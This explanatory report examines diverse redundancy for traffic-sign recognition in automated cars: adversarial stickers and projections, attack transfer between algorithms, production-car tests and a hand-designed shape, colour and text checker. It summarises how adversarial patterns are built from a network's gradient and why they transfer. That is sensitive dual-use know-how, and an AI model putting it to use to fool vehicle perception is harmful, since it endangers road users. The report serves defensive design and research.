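# Checking a self-driving car's neural perception with a second, different algorithm

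## How a car reads signs, how it is deceived, and what a checker adds

Traffic sign recognition is the part of a car's software that finds road signs in camera images and works out what they mean. In many ordinary cars, it displays the current speed limit on the dashboard. An automated car needs it to obey the rules of the road. Nearly every current system uses a deep neural network, a program trained on thousands of labelled photographs instead of written as a set of rules by hand. These networks are very good at reading ordinary signs, but someone can alter a sign, for instance with a few stickers, so that the network misreads it while human drivers usually still read it correctly. Researchers have studied this weakness since at least 2017. An input deliberately altered to cause such a mistake is called an adversarial example.

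One remedy is to run a second, differently built program on the same sign and treat disagreement as a warning. This is a form of diverse redundancy, in which two or more components do the same job in different ways so that one cause is less likely to make them all fail. The main classifier is the network whose reading the car normally acts on, and the checker is the second program. How much a checker can help depends on where in the sign-reading process a deception takes effect and how often deceptions work outside the laboratory.

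### One stop sign, from the camera to the brake

Take a car approaching a junction with a stop sign beside the road. The front camera delivers something like twenty images a second, and in them the sign grows from a reddish dot to a legible octagon. Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*, split what happens next into two tasks. Detection finds the sign in the image and puts a box around it. Classification takes the contents of the box and picks a label from a fixed list of sign types. A simple system cuts the box out of the picture, resizes it and passes it to a classifier, which produces a score for every label on the list: 0.95 for "stop", perhaps, 0.02 for "yield", and scraps for everything else. The label with the highest score is the reading. (Some designs do both tasks in one pass of a single network, but a place and a label still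 come out at the end.)

The system then has to act on the label. It rarely relies on a single frame, because the camera captures many as the car approaches the sign. The software combines the readings in some way and passes the result to whatever controls the brakes or, in a driver aid, to a symbol on the dashboard. The whole approach to one sign is a single demand, meaning one occasion on which the system must read a sign correctly. Many published success rates count frames, which are easy to confuse with demands, but the car may still stop even if the network misreads a third of the frames.

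A car also has fewer ways to check a sign than to check most other things on the road. Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, can confirm that a lorry is there. It cannot make up for a misread sign, as Pavlitska and colleagues point out, because only the camera picks up what is on the sign's face. A second check will therefore usually have to use the same camera image.

### Three deceptions, and the accidents that resemble them

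In a hiding attack, the detector fails to draw a box around a real sign, and the car drives on through the junction. In a misclassification attack, the box is in the right place but the label is wrong, so a stop sign is read as a speed limit. In an appearing attack, the car reports a sign where there is none. Schneier's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* describes an appearing attack on a real car. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University briefly projected images of signs and pedestrians onto the road, and Tesla's driver-assistance system stopped the car without warning.

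A checker needs different abilities to catch misread, hidden and phantom signs. The main system still draws a box around a misread sign, so the checker can read the same patch of the image again. If the main system misses a hidden sign, it draws no box, and a checker that only receives those boxes can't catch the error. A designer who wants protection against hiding has to let the checker search the whole image on its own. To reject a phantom sign, the checker needs a way to output "no sign here", which a classifier restricted to a list of sign types lacks.

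Signs can also become hard to read without an attacker, as when mud covers them, low sun washes them out, or their film fades and peels. According to Fraunhofer's *What happens when AI gets confused*, changing very few pixels can be enough to make a neural network decide wrongly, and a few leaves are enough to cause this. Such accidents are hard to tell from tampering by appearance, because some of the attacks Pavlitska and colleagues list imitate shadows and raindrops.

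Dirt lands on a sign by chance, whereas an attacker has usually used a computer to search for a pattern that makes a network fail, testing candidates on a practice network. This gives some reason to expect that a pattern tuned to one algorithm won't fool a differently built one. There is no similar reason to expect the second algorithm to work in fog, which degrades the image before either algorithm receives it. A single condition that makes both fail, as fog can, is called a common cause.

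When the two algorithms disagree about a sign that nobody has tampered with, the disagreement is a false alarm, because it wrongly suggests an attack. One of them has still made a mistake, so a cautious car might do well to slow down.

### The stop-sign stickers of 2018

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (preprint 2017, conference paper 2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, which caused a neural network to classify it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Most popular accounts of the problem are still based on this experiment.

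The team built the two target networks itself. One could label 17 common American signs and scored 91% on its test images. The other, trained mostly on German signs, scored 95.7%. The team had full access to the internals of both networks while designing the stickers, which makes this a white-box attack.

In the stationary tests, the researchers photographed the sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. With stickers that looked like abstract art, the American-sign network classified the sign as "Speed Limit 45" at all 15 positions. A graffiti-like design caused the same error at 10. In the moving tests, they mounted a phone in a car, drove towards the sign from about 250 feet away at no more than 20 mph, and ran the classifier on every tenth frame. With the abstract stickers, 84.8% of those frames were classified as "Speed Limit 45". With a separate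 set of stickers made for it, the other network classified the sign as "Speed Limit 80" in 80% of the stationary positions and 87.5% of the frames from the moving car.

These results are good, but they cover only classification. The network received signs already cropped from each image by hand, so the test did not depend on detection. When the team used partly random crops instead, the American-sign network gave the intended wrong label only 70% of the time on average, though it gave some wrong label 90% of the time. The stationary result was 100%, but some of the scores behind it were close. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, the network gave 0.37 to the speed limit and 0.31 to "stop".

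Lu and colleagues (2017) addressed the missing detection step the same year in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They tried the altered stop signs on two standard detectors, and neither was fooled. Pavlitska and colleagues recount that Lu's group soon deceived a detector, but only with large, obvious changes to the sign's face. The detector still put its box in the right place but labelled the contents as something else, such as a vase. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis and colleagues (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign reader, using altered speed-limit signs in real driving conditions.

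### What happened on production cars

Researchers at the University of California, Irvine ran the first broad test of commercial systems and presented it at a security conference in February 2025. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four recent models from brands that sell well in the United States. Two of the cars could display stop signs and three could display speed limits (one did both), giving five pairings of car and sign.

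The team tried three published hiding attacks on each pairing: RP2, the Eykholt group's method, adapted to detectors; SIB, from 2019; and FTE, from 2022, whose inventors reported success against an unnamed commercial car. The manufacturers keep their networks secret, so the team made each attack's patterns on two publicly available networks and hoped they would also work on the cars. Success on a model other than the one a pattern was designed for is called transfer. The three attacks, two public networks and five pairings gave 30 combinations. The team tested each combination in three drives at 5 mph, on an empty car park roof in afternoon sun, and counted an attack as successful if the dashboard failed to show the sign when it should have.

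Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations had no effect. The other two, both on the same car, hid the stop sign on all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the attacks' original papers. The published rates also did not predict which attacks would work. FTE, with a published transfer rate of 89.8%, failed on every car, while RP2, with 18.9%, produced one of the two successes. Three runs are too few to show that any single combination always or never works. A pattern that works 60% of the time will succeed on all three runs about one time in five.

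Wang and colleagues think that memory explains much of the gap. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they passed the spot. On a car with this design, a hiding attack fails if the car detects the sign even once, while an appearing attack needs only one false detection to succeed.

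They suppose that the approach to a sign contains *m* stretches of road, each long enough for the car to detect a sign and store it, and that the pattern works in any one stretch with probability *x*. A hiding attack has to work in every stretch, so it succeeds with probability *x*^*m*, while an appearing attack has to work only once, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *x*)^*m*. If *x* is one half and *m* is five, a hiding attack succeeds about 3% of the time and an appearing attack about 97%.

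The last two columns of this table cover attacks on academic networks whose internals the attacker knows. They use a fuller version of the formula, in which *x* varies with distance.

| Hiding attack | Transfer rate in its original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars | Frames deceived, academic network | Modelled success over the whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
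| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The attacks' success rate drops sharply from single frames to whole approaches, but the formula probably exaggerates the drop. Multiplying the probabilities treats each stretch of the approach as independent, and a pattern that deceives a network at 20 metres presumably has a better than average chance at 15. Memory cannot be the whole explanation for why attacks failed on the cars, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the one car deceived by two attacks had it. Maps did not help the cars either, since no map lists a temporary sign on a car park roof. Perhaps the networks inside the cars differ enough from the public ones to resist the attacks, but these are closed products, and the paper leaves the cause open.

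The team tested only sign hiding on production cars. In announcing the results, UC Irvine (2025) also described nonexistent signs appearing to some vehicles, but the study's figures for fake signs come from academic networks, where SIB reached 64.2% by transfer once the formula accounted for memory. The study left out misclassification, so it gives no production-car figure for the deception that Eykholt's stickers made famous, in which a car reads a stop sign as a speed limit.

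### Newer patterns at the edge of the sign

Attack research has moved towards patterns that people overlook. In *The Outline of Deception* (2025), Ji, Hu and colleagues confined their pattern to a thin band along the sign's outer edge, in colours close to the sign's own, and left the number or symbol in the middle clear. The band covered less than a tenth of the image on average. In digital images, it made four different networks mislabel between 80% and 92% of the test signs at the best point in each run. Any wrong label counted as a success, which is an easier target than the particular speed limit that Eykholt's team wanted.

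They then printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from between half a metre and a metre and a half away. The network that the patterns targeted misread 78.3% of the photographs. Three other networks misread between 43% and 52%. Success fell with distance, and the team tested neither a car nor a full-size sign. After the Irvine results nobody should carry these percentages over to traffic. But they ought to worry anyone who plans to use a second neural network as the checker, because close to half of the photographs deceived networks that the attack had not targeted. (The patterns came from the practice network whose patterns had transferred best in digital tests, so this may be a high estimate.)

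### Bosch's second reader

In January 2020, Bosch, a German engineering company that develops cameras and other components for sign recognition, described a defence similar to the one this report examines. The Wall Street Journal reported this in *Bosch Deploys AI to Prevent Attacks on Car Electronics* (2020), and Low (2020) reproduces the text in *New AI Designed To Protect Cars Electronics From Hackers*. Michael Bolle, then Bosch's chief technology officer, called it a multipath approach. A deep network reads the sign while a separate process that uses "computer vision" analyses the same information in a different way. A difference between the two results can indicate that someone is trying to spoof the system.

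The report describes the second process only vaguely, as algorithms that seek to emulate human visual processing. That could describe many programs, and deep networks are themselves a kind of computer vision. Bosch most likely meant the hand-designed methods that sign recognition relied on before neural networks took over. Pavlitska and colleagues trace those methods to the characteristic shapes and colours of signs.

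The defence is explicitly based on the premise that the attack targets only the network. The tape was arranged to fool the network, not the checker, so the checker should still read "stop". The Irvine tests loosely support this, since patterns made for one network mostly failed on unknown systems. The edge patches are evidence against it, at least where both readers are neural networks. Neither study tested the kind of checker Bosch seems to have had in mind. The premise also depends partly on what the attacker knows, because one who knows about the checker can try to deceive both readers at once (an adaptive attack).

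It is harder to accept the report's second claim, that only a deliberate attack triggers the defence and that dust or dirt on a sign is unlikely to cause trouble. The two labels can also differ because the checker misreads a faded sign that the network reads correctly, and the difference alone doesn't reveal the cause. For the claim to hold, the network and the checker would both have to be nearly perfect on dirty signs or make the same mistakes on them, and a checker that makes the same mistakes as the network can't catch them.

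A discrepancy between the two readings does not show which is correct, so the system needs a rule, called the adjudicator, to turn them into one decision. Neither the Journal's report nor TechHQ's *How Bosch is trying to solve ‘low tech’ autonomous vehicle threats* describes one. A web search turns up no Bosch paper, patent or test result on the sign check. The nearest document is *Device and method to improve the robustness against ‘adversarial examples’* (Cohen, Schmidt and Kolter, 2025), a patent Bosch holds jointly with Carnegie Mellon University, whose title concerns robustness in general. Bosch's proposal states the idea clearly, but there is no public evidence from Bosch on how well it works.

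### A running example, with invented numbers

To illustrate the difficulty with invented numbers, suppose that the main classifier and the checker each misread 1 in 100 untampered stop signs, and that someone has tampered with 1 stop sign in a million.

The error rate is at least not absurd. The four networks that Ji and colleagues trained misread between 0.6% and 3.2% of ordinary test images. These rates are for single images, and a car that combines many frames should do better over a whole demand. The production cars at Irvine displayed the untampered sign correctly on all 15 runs, but 15 runs are too few to distinguish an error rate of 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000.

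The tampering rate is a guess unsupported by data. The Journal reported in January 2020 that nobody had identified a serious incident of this type outside laboratories and test environments. That report is more than six years old, so it cannot establish whether this is still true in late 2026. The later studies described above are all experiments by researchers, so they do not provide a rate either.

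Suppose a fleet of cars encounters a million stop signs, one of which carries an attacker's stickers. The main classifier and the checker each misread about 10,000 signs. If they never misread the same sign, they disagree on about 20,000 signs that nobody has tampered with. Even if the checker always catches the tampered sign, a disagreement has only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being an attack. At these rates, Bosch's rule that a discrepancy signals spoofing would be wrong almost every time it was triggered.

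Fewer disagreements would not necessarily be an improvement. The two error rates don't determine how many of the 10,000 signs misread by the main classifier are also misread by the checker, which could be anywhere from none to all of them. A coincident failure occurs when both misread the same sign, and if they also choose the same wrong label, the car gets no warning.

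## Why a deception made for one algorithm can fail on another

An attacker can make the main classifier and the checker fail on the same sign even if their random errors rarely coincide. Whether one set of stickers on the sign fools both depends on which properties of the image each algorithm uses.

To make an adversarial example, an attacker usually starts with an ordinary picture and a network whose internals they know. For every pixel, they calculate how much the network's score for the correct label would change if that pixel became slightly lighter or darker. The list of these values is the network's gradient. The attacker then changes the picture in the direction that lowers the score fastest, while limiting how visible the change is. Another algorithm has a different gradient, so the same change affects its score only to the extent that both algorithms rely on the same properties of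 the image.

### A worked example

Suppose the main classifier uses 101 features to decide whether a sign is a stop sign. A feature is any number that a program computes from an image, such as how closely an outline matches an octagon. One feature here measures shape, and the other 100 measure small patterns of texture. The score is 0.5 times the shape feature plus 0.05 times each texture feature, and a positive score means "stop". (These are invented numbers, but many real networks also end in a weighted sum of features.)

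On an ordinary stop sign, the shape feature is 1 and each texture feature is 0.2, so the score is 0.5 + 100 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 1.5. Each texture feature contributes only 0.01, but together they contribute 1.0, twice as much as the shape. An attacker who changes every texture feature from 0.2 to −0.2 lowers the score by 2, to −0.5. The main classifier then no longer classifies the sign as "stop", although a person still sees an octagon.

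The checker's score is the shape feature minus 0.5. It contains no texture terms, so it stays at 0.5 throughout the attack.

In this example, a second neural network replaces the shape checker. Its score is 0.4 times shape plus 0.06 times each of 100 texture features, 80 of which the main classifier also uses. The score starts at 1.6. The attack changes the 80 shared features from 0.2 to −0.2 and leaves the other 20 at 0.2, so the texture part drops from 1.2 to 0.06 × (20 × 0.2 − 80 × 0.2) = −0.72. The total falls to −0.32, so the attack fools a network that the attacker never saw. It would have worked with only 67 shared features.

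The opposite attack can cause an error in the checker alone. If tape or a branch hides the outline and the shape feature drops to 0, the checker's score falls to −0.5 while the main classifier's score stays at 1.0.

| Score (positive means "stop") | Ordinary sign | Textures reversed | Outline hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main classifier | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Shape checker | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Second network | 1.6 | −0.32 | 1.2 |

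The example slightly understates the shape checker's vulnerability, because the attacker didn't change the shape. The main classifier also gives some weight to shape, so an attacker who followed its gradient exactly would lower that feature too. If every feature can move by 0.4, shape falls to 0.6 and the checker's score falls to 0.1. The checker still classifies the sign correctly, but some mud on the sign could then make it fail.

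### The same mechanism as a formula

In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derived a formula for this. They measure an attack's effect by the target's loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. For small changes to the image,

rise in loss ≈ ε × ‖g‖ × cos θ

where ε is the size of the change and ‖g‖ is the length of the target's gradient, which measures how sensitive the target is in its most sensitive direction. The angle θ lies between the target's gradient and that of the network the attacker practised on. If the two gradients point the same way, cos θ is 1 and the attack works as well as if the attacker had known the target. If they are at right angles, cos θ is 0 and the attack does nothing.

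In the worked example, the attacker moves 100 features by 0.4 each, a change of total length 4. The second network's gradient has length 0.72, and the cosine of the angle between that gradient and the attack is about 0.67. The product of these three numbers is roughly 1.92, which matches the fall from 1.6 to −0.32. For the shape checker, the cosine is 0, so the product is also 0.

A designer can therefore try to make a checker less sensitive to all input changes or make its gradient point in a different direction from the network's. Demontis and colleagues found that simpler, more strongly regularised models (ones whose training penalises complexity) tend to have shorter gradients and resist attack better. They warn against comparing gradient lengths between different kinds of algorithm, so a short gradient in a shape checker doesn't show that it is safer than a network. Practice models can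 be compared by the angle between their gradients and the target's, and in their tests, attacks transferred better when the gradients were more closely aligned.

The size of the attack also matters. In the worked example, moving each texture feature by just over 0.3 defeats the main classifier, but the second network's output is still about 0.16, which means "stop". An attacker who wants the deception to work on both will therefore make a larger change than the main classifier alone requires.

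The formula is a straight-line approximation that is reliable only for small changes to an image, and stickers are not small changes. It can be wrong even in digital tests. *FlyHack* (2026) compared six conventional image networks and 50 models of a fly's visual system whose wiring was constrained by a map of the fly's neural connections. Conventional networks of the same size that differed only in their random starting point had gradients with an average cosine of −0.08. This suggests that attacks should not transfer between them, but half of the fixed-size attacks did. A low cosine on the unaltered image is therefore weak evidence that an attack will fail on the checker.

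### Features that predict well and mean nothing to people

One explanation for why two separately trained networks would share 80 texture features out of 100 is that training rewards only accuracy, so each network picks up any pattern that helps predict the label, including patterns people can't see.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a small mathematical model in which an attack transfers between classifiers. The data contain one strong feature, which matches the true label 95% of the time, and many weak ones. With 100 weak features of suitable strength, each alone would be right only about 62% of the time, but their average would be right more than 99% of the time. Training for accuracy therefore favours the average. If an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.6 of its standard deviation towards the wrong label, the average indicates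 the wrong label too, and accuracy drops below 1%. Any classifier trained for accuracy on data of this kind will use the same weak features, so the same attack will work on it.

A classifier that used only the strong feature would resist this attack, but it would be wrong on 5% of ordinary inputs. In this model, no classifier that is right at least 99% of the time on ordinary data can be right more than 19% of the time under attack. This is a problem for checkers, because a robust checker's extra mistakes would appear as false alarms. Real signs need not follow the model, however, and a clearly visible octagon may well indicate a stop sign correctly more than 95% of the time.

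In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues looked for such features in real photographs. They took a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, altered each picture slightly so that a trained network put it in a wrong class, and relabelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on only these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

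The new network got 63.3% right when the team chose the wrong labels at random. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original pictures gives 95.3%. In a harder version, every class had one fixed wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible content of the training pictures would consistently give the wrong answer. The network still got 43.7% right. It can only have learned this from the tiny alterations, so these must contain patterns that help to classify real photographs.

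To connect this to transfer, the team trained five network designs on pictures altered to deceive ResNet-50, a widely used image network. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often deceived the designs that had learned most from these pictures. Five designs is a small sample, but the result fits the idea that transfer comes from shared brittle features.

Some adversarial examples don't fit this account. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite a set that Preetum Nakkiran designed not to transfer, and a new network trained on it cannot learn to classify well. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots in one particular set of trained weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the brittle features are useful at all. It argues that if they were as useful as natural ones, networks should learn good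 general representations from them alone. A different checker should protect well against bugs, but an attacker who wants transfer will prefer to exploit features that many networks share.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many brittle features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. On a stop sign, such a feature might respond to part of a letter or one corner of the octagon. If the hypothesis is right, a shape checker could have more in common with a neural network than its designer expects.

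Two networks can also use the same features but store them differently. Networks often pack many features into overlapping internal signals, and *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) found that attacks can exploit the overlaps. When correlations across the training data led two models to arrange their features similarly, 98% of attacks made for one also worked on the other. That fell to 33% when only pairs of features were correlated, and to 5% when none were.

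Other researchers describe transfer geometrically. A decision boundary is the set of images at which a classifier switches from one label to another. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found that the boundaries of different networks align well, which partly explains why attacks designed to cause any wrong label, rather than a specific one, transfer. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) measured the distances between models' boundaries. In one direction, the boundary of a simple statistical model lay about 4 units from the data, and other models' boundaries lay less than 1 unit from that boundary. An attack that goes somewhat past one model's boundary will therefore probably cross the nearby boundaries of other models too.

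Similar boundaries are only a rough guide to whether an altered image will transfer. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) points out that a particular image transfers if it crosses one of the target's own boundaries, however alike the two models are elsewhere. The geometry also does not explain why the boundaries are similar. Shared training data seems the most likely cause, since it offers both networks the same useful patterns.

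### Five learning methods in 2016

If shared features cause transfer, changing the type of algorithm should help only when it changes the features. In an early study, *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) tested transfer across types. They trained five kinds of classifier to read handwritten digits from 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images: a deep neural network, logistic regression, a linear support vector machine, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour method. They then made adversarial examples for each and tried them on the others.

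Logistic regression and the support vector machine both score an image by a weighted sum of its pixels, and they differ mainly in how training sets the weights. The support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the images designed to deceive logistic regression. So although the two algorithms differ mathematically, a checker built from one would be almost useless against attacks on the other.

The decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the image, misread 87.42% of the same images. It was the weakest target, with error rates from 47.20% to 89.29% depending on which algorithm the images were made to fool. These high rates probably reflect the tree's fragility more than features it shares with the other algorithms. The deep network was the most resistant, with error rates from 0.82% to 38.27%, and the nearest-neighbour method, which copies the labels of the most similar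 training images, also resisted well. A majority vote of all five algorithms misread up to 44.14% of the images.

When the team used each method to train five models on separate sets of 10,000 digits, more than 94% of attacks transferred between the logistic regression models and at least 49% between the deep networks. The models shared weaknesses despite their separate training data, presumably because all the digits came from the same collection and contained the same patterns.

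These figures are mainly of historical interest. The attacks were strong, changing each pixel by up to a quarter of the range from black to white, and the reported ranges may include attacks tested on the same model used to create them. The attacks designed for the decision tree also changed the images much less than the others did, so they were less likely to transfer.

### Edge features designed by hand

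All five of those classifiers worked on raw pixels. Someone building a sign checker might instead use hand-designed features, hoping that an attack on a network would no longer work once the picture was converted to those features. Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*. They used histograms of oriented gradients, which divide a picture into small cells and record how strongly edges run in each direction.

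The team made adversarial examples on one neural network, VGG16, and tested them on four classical methods and a small neural network, all using the edge features. Depending on the method and settings, these classifiers lost between 16.6% and 59.1% of their accuracy. AlexNet, an ordinary neural network used for comparison, lost 14.4%. The team concludes that hand-designed features offer no inherent protection.

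That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The classifiers had to sort pictures into ten classes of everyday objects using features poorly suited to the task, and the team scored them on the pictures they had trained on. One support vector machine got 74% of those right but only 33% in cross-validation, which uses pictures held back from training. It had evidently memorised many answers, and random noise might have changed these just as well, but the team did not test that. Memorisation cannot be the whole explanation, though, because a simpler support vector machine scored about 42% on both, and the attack cut that to 27%.

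Two results fit this mechanism. First, a crude one-step attack did more damage than a refined ten-step one in every comparison. The team suspects that the refined attack exploits features specific to VGG16 that the edge histograms discard, while the crude one disturbs the edges themselves. Second, adjusting for contrast over larger areas of the picture raised the share of accuracy that the first support vector machine kept under the crude attack from 42% to 69%. A checker that fits one outline to the whole sign averages over an even larger area, so it may do even better, but the team did not test one.

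### Which differences count

*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) is a careful comparison of networks on a different task, spotting deepfakes, which are pictures of faces that software has altered or generated. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira trained 60 detectors, combining six network designs with two kinds of pretraining (the general training a network receives before its actual task) and five sets of training fakes. They made attacks on every detector, tried them on all the others, and compared pairs of detectors that shared a property with otherwise similar pairs that did not. The table gives the extra transfer between pairs that shared each property, in percentage points.

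| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad family of designs | 3.7 | 7.1 |

AutoAttack is a standard set of digital attacks. CW-EOT searches for a change that still works after slight rotation, shifting, rescaling and added noise. A sticker has to keep working under similar variation as a car approaches, so the CW-EOT column is probably the better guide for road signs. In that column, shared pretraining and shared data each increased transfer more than an identical design did. Using the exact same design twice is still a bad idea, but switching to another broad family of designs gains little by itself.

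Average transfer was low, at 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for CW-EOT. The team then picked the most successful attack for each image from a pool of detectors, excluding any that shared the target's design or were trained on all the same fakes. These attacks succeeded on 64.5% of images on average. A real attacker would need feedback from the target to choose so well. Even so, a checker that resists attacks made using one practice network may be weak against attacks made using others.

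Results on traffic signs are mixed too. In digital tests of the edge patterns made by Ji and colleagues, transfer between networks reached 74.0%, but patterns made on three common designs transferred poorly to a fourth network, Gtsrb-CNN. The team suggests that Gtsrb-CNN's different architecture may be the reason, but did not isolate it from other causes. An unusual architecture does not guarantee protection. When *FlyHack* grouped its models by how well attacks transferred between them, the fly models did not separate from the conventional networks.

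Adversarial training, a common way to harden a network by including adversarial examples in its training, can make two networks more alike. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that adversarial examples transferred weakly between ordinary classifiers but more strongly between hardened ones, even across architectures. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) suggests this happens because hardened networks come to rely on the same meaningful parts of the image. Hardening both the main classifier and the checker this way may improve each one but make them less different from each other.

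A second network can also learn different features from the same training data. In *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries*, Alam, Datta and colleagues (2022) cut each picture into blocks and shuffled the blocks before training a second network, so that it could not rely on the usual arrangement of parts. In their example pictures, the two networks' gradients looked clearly different.

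Having a second algorithm check a different feature helps only if that feature bears on the decision the car has to make. The sign reader in *Rogue Signs*, by Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018), combined a hand-designed circle finder with a neural network that labelled whatever the finder picked out. The team disguised adversarial examples as round logos and advertisements, printed them 30 inches wide and drove past with a camera. When the finder picked out the object, the network gave the intended false label in 56.6% of frames for the logos and 95.2% for the custom-made signs. The circle finder was working correctly, since the objects were round. Similarly, a checker that only measures outlines can distinguish a stop sign from a speed limit sign, but not a limit of 30 from one of 80, because both speed limit signs have the same outline.

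In principle, the safest second algorithm is one that measures a different physical quantity from the first. Stickers change the light that a sign reflects into the camera but barely change its distance from the car, so an attack calculated from a camera network's gradient has almost no effect on a distance measurement. This argument rests on the mechanism alone, because the transfer studies described here all compared algorithms that worked on the same images. Most sign checkers must still work from the camera image, so they will have to use different features of it from the first algorithm. When choosing a checker, a designer should give more weight to those features, and to any pretraining or data the two algorithms share, than to the number of layers or the network family. The designer also needs to measure separately how often the two algorithms fail together on ordinary signs.

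## Building a sign checker from shape, colour and text

A stop sign is red, has eight sides and, in many countries, carries the word STOP. A programmer can write a test for each of these properties, so a checker built from them should depend less on the fine textures that many adversarial examples exploit. Bosch was probably considering something similar in 2020. Learned methods replaced such tests mainly because they handled the variety of real photographs better, and a hand-designed checker is likely to handle that variety poorly.

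### From photograph to label

*Explainable and Trustworthy Traffic Sign Detection for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Chaghazardi, Fallah and Tamaddoni-Nezhad, 2023) describes a stop-sign detector, built at the University of Surrey, that follows the usual steps. Most of these steps use OpenCV, a free image-processing library.

The program first removes the background, so that a red van behind the sign won't count as part of it. It then smooths the picture by averaging each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour, which removes grain but keeps edges sharp.

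Next, the program looks for colours. The designer sets a lower and an upper limit for each colour, and the program marks every pixel whose value falls between them to form a mask. It then removes small patches from the mask and tidies up the rest.

The checker then traces the boundary of the mask and fits a polygon to it. Eight corners suggest a stop sign, and three suggest a yield sign. A separate text reader looks for words and digits. Finally, a rule turns these findings into a label. For example, the rule for a stop sign might require a red octagon with the word STOP on it.

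The entries in this table follow from how the steps work. The Surrey team did not test the steps one by one.

| Step | Withstands | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Background removal | Clutter behind the sign | The sign blends into its surroundings, or the program trims off a corner |
| Smoothing | Camera grain, faint changes to pixels | The alteration has sharp edges, as a sticker does |
| Colour mask | Moderate shade, small black or white stickers | Glare turns red to white, fading weakens it, or street lighting shifts it |
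| Outline | Stickers and graffiti well inside the border | A branch, snow or tape breaks the edge, or the sign is far away |
| Text | Fading, damage to the edge | The letters are tiny, covered or in another language |

The outline step depends on a tolerance that is easy to set wrong. The usual polygon routine joins two far-apart points on the boundary with a straight line, then adds the boundary point furthest from that line as a new corner. It repeats this until every point on the boundary is within the tolerance of the polygon. With a tolerance of 2% of the perimeter, a perfect octagon and a perfect circle both give eight corners, because no point on the circle is more than about 1.2% of the perimeter from an eight-cornered polygon. A round speed-limit sign would then pass as an octagon. With a tolerance of 1%, the circle gives 16 corners and the program can tell it from an octagon. For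 a sign 30 pixels wide, however, 1% of the perimeter is less than one pixel, so a slightly ragged edge can add corners to a real octagon.

Text needs even more pixels. The letters on an American stop sign are about a third as tall as the sign, so they are roughly 10 pixels high when the sign is 30 pixels wide. A checker that relies on the word can therefore confirm the sign only once the car is fairly close. It also needs a word list for each country, since the word on a stop sign is ARRÊT in Quebec and ALTO in Mexico. Japanese stop signs are triangular, so the outline test would also fail there.

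The number of tests a sign must pass matters as much as the quality of each test. Suppose that the colour, outline and word tests each recognise 95% of real stop signs (an invented figure) and fail independently. A rule that requires all three recognises only 86%, so in the earlier example of a fleet that encounters a million stop signs, it would fail to confirm about 143,000. A rule that requires any two recognises 99%, but it also accepts a red octagonal advertisement. In practice, the tests don't fail independently, because the program traces the outline from the colour mask, so glare that spoils the mask also spoils the outline.

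### A detector that learned its own rule

The Surrey team used inductive logic programming to learn the final rule instead of writing it by hand. This kind of machine learning takes facts about a few examples and searches for a logical rule that covers the positive examples and excludes the negative ones. For one stop sign, the image steps produced the facts that it contains red and white, is an octagon, and has a word that closely matches "stop". For a speed-limit sign, the facts were red, white, a circle and the number 30.

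The team tried two learning programs. Metagol learned a rule from one stop sign and one other sign, and the rule classified every remaining picture correctly. Aleph needed eight of each to do as well. Both learned the same rule, that a sign is a stop sign if it contains a word that closely matches "stop".

The team then tested the rule on two sets of attacked stop signs. The first used RP2, the Eykholt group's sticker method, in three styles. The second used AdvCam, which disguises the adversarial pattern as natural-looking stains and had made a network classify a stop sign as a "barber shop". For comparison, the team ran a conventional neural network that had been trained on tens of thousands of German signs and had scored 97.6% on ordinary German test signs.

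| Test pictures | Neural network | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary signs | 100% | 100% |
| RP2, subtle pattern | 0% | 100% |
| RP2, graffiti | 0% | 100% |
| RP2, abstract art | 6.6% | 100% |
| AdvCam, stains | 66.6% | 100% |

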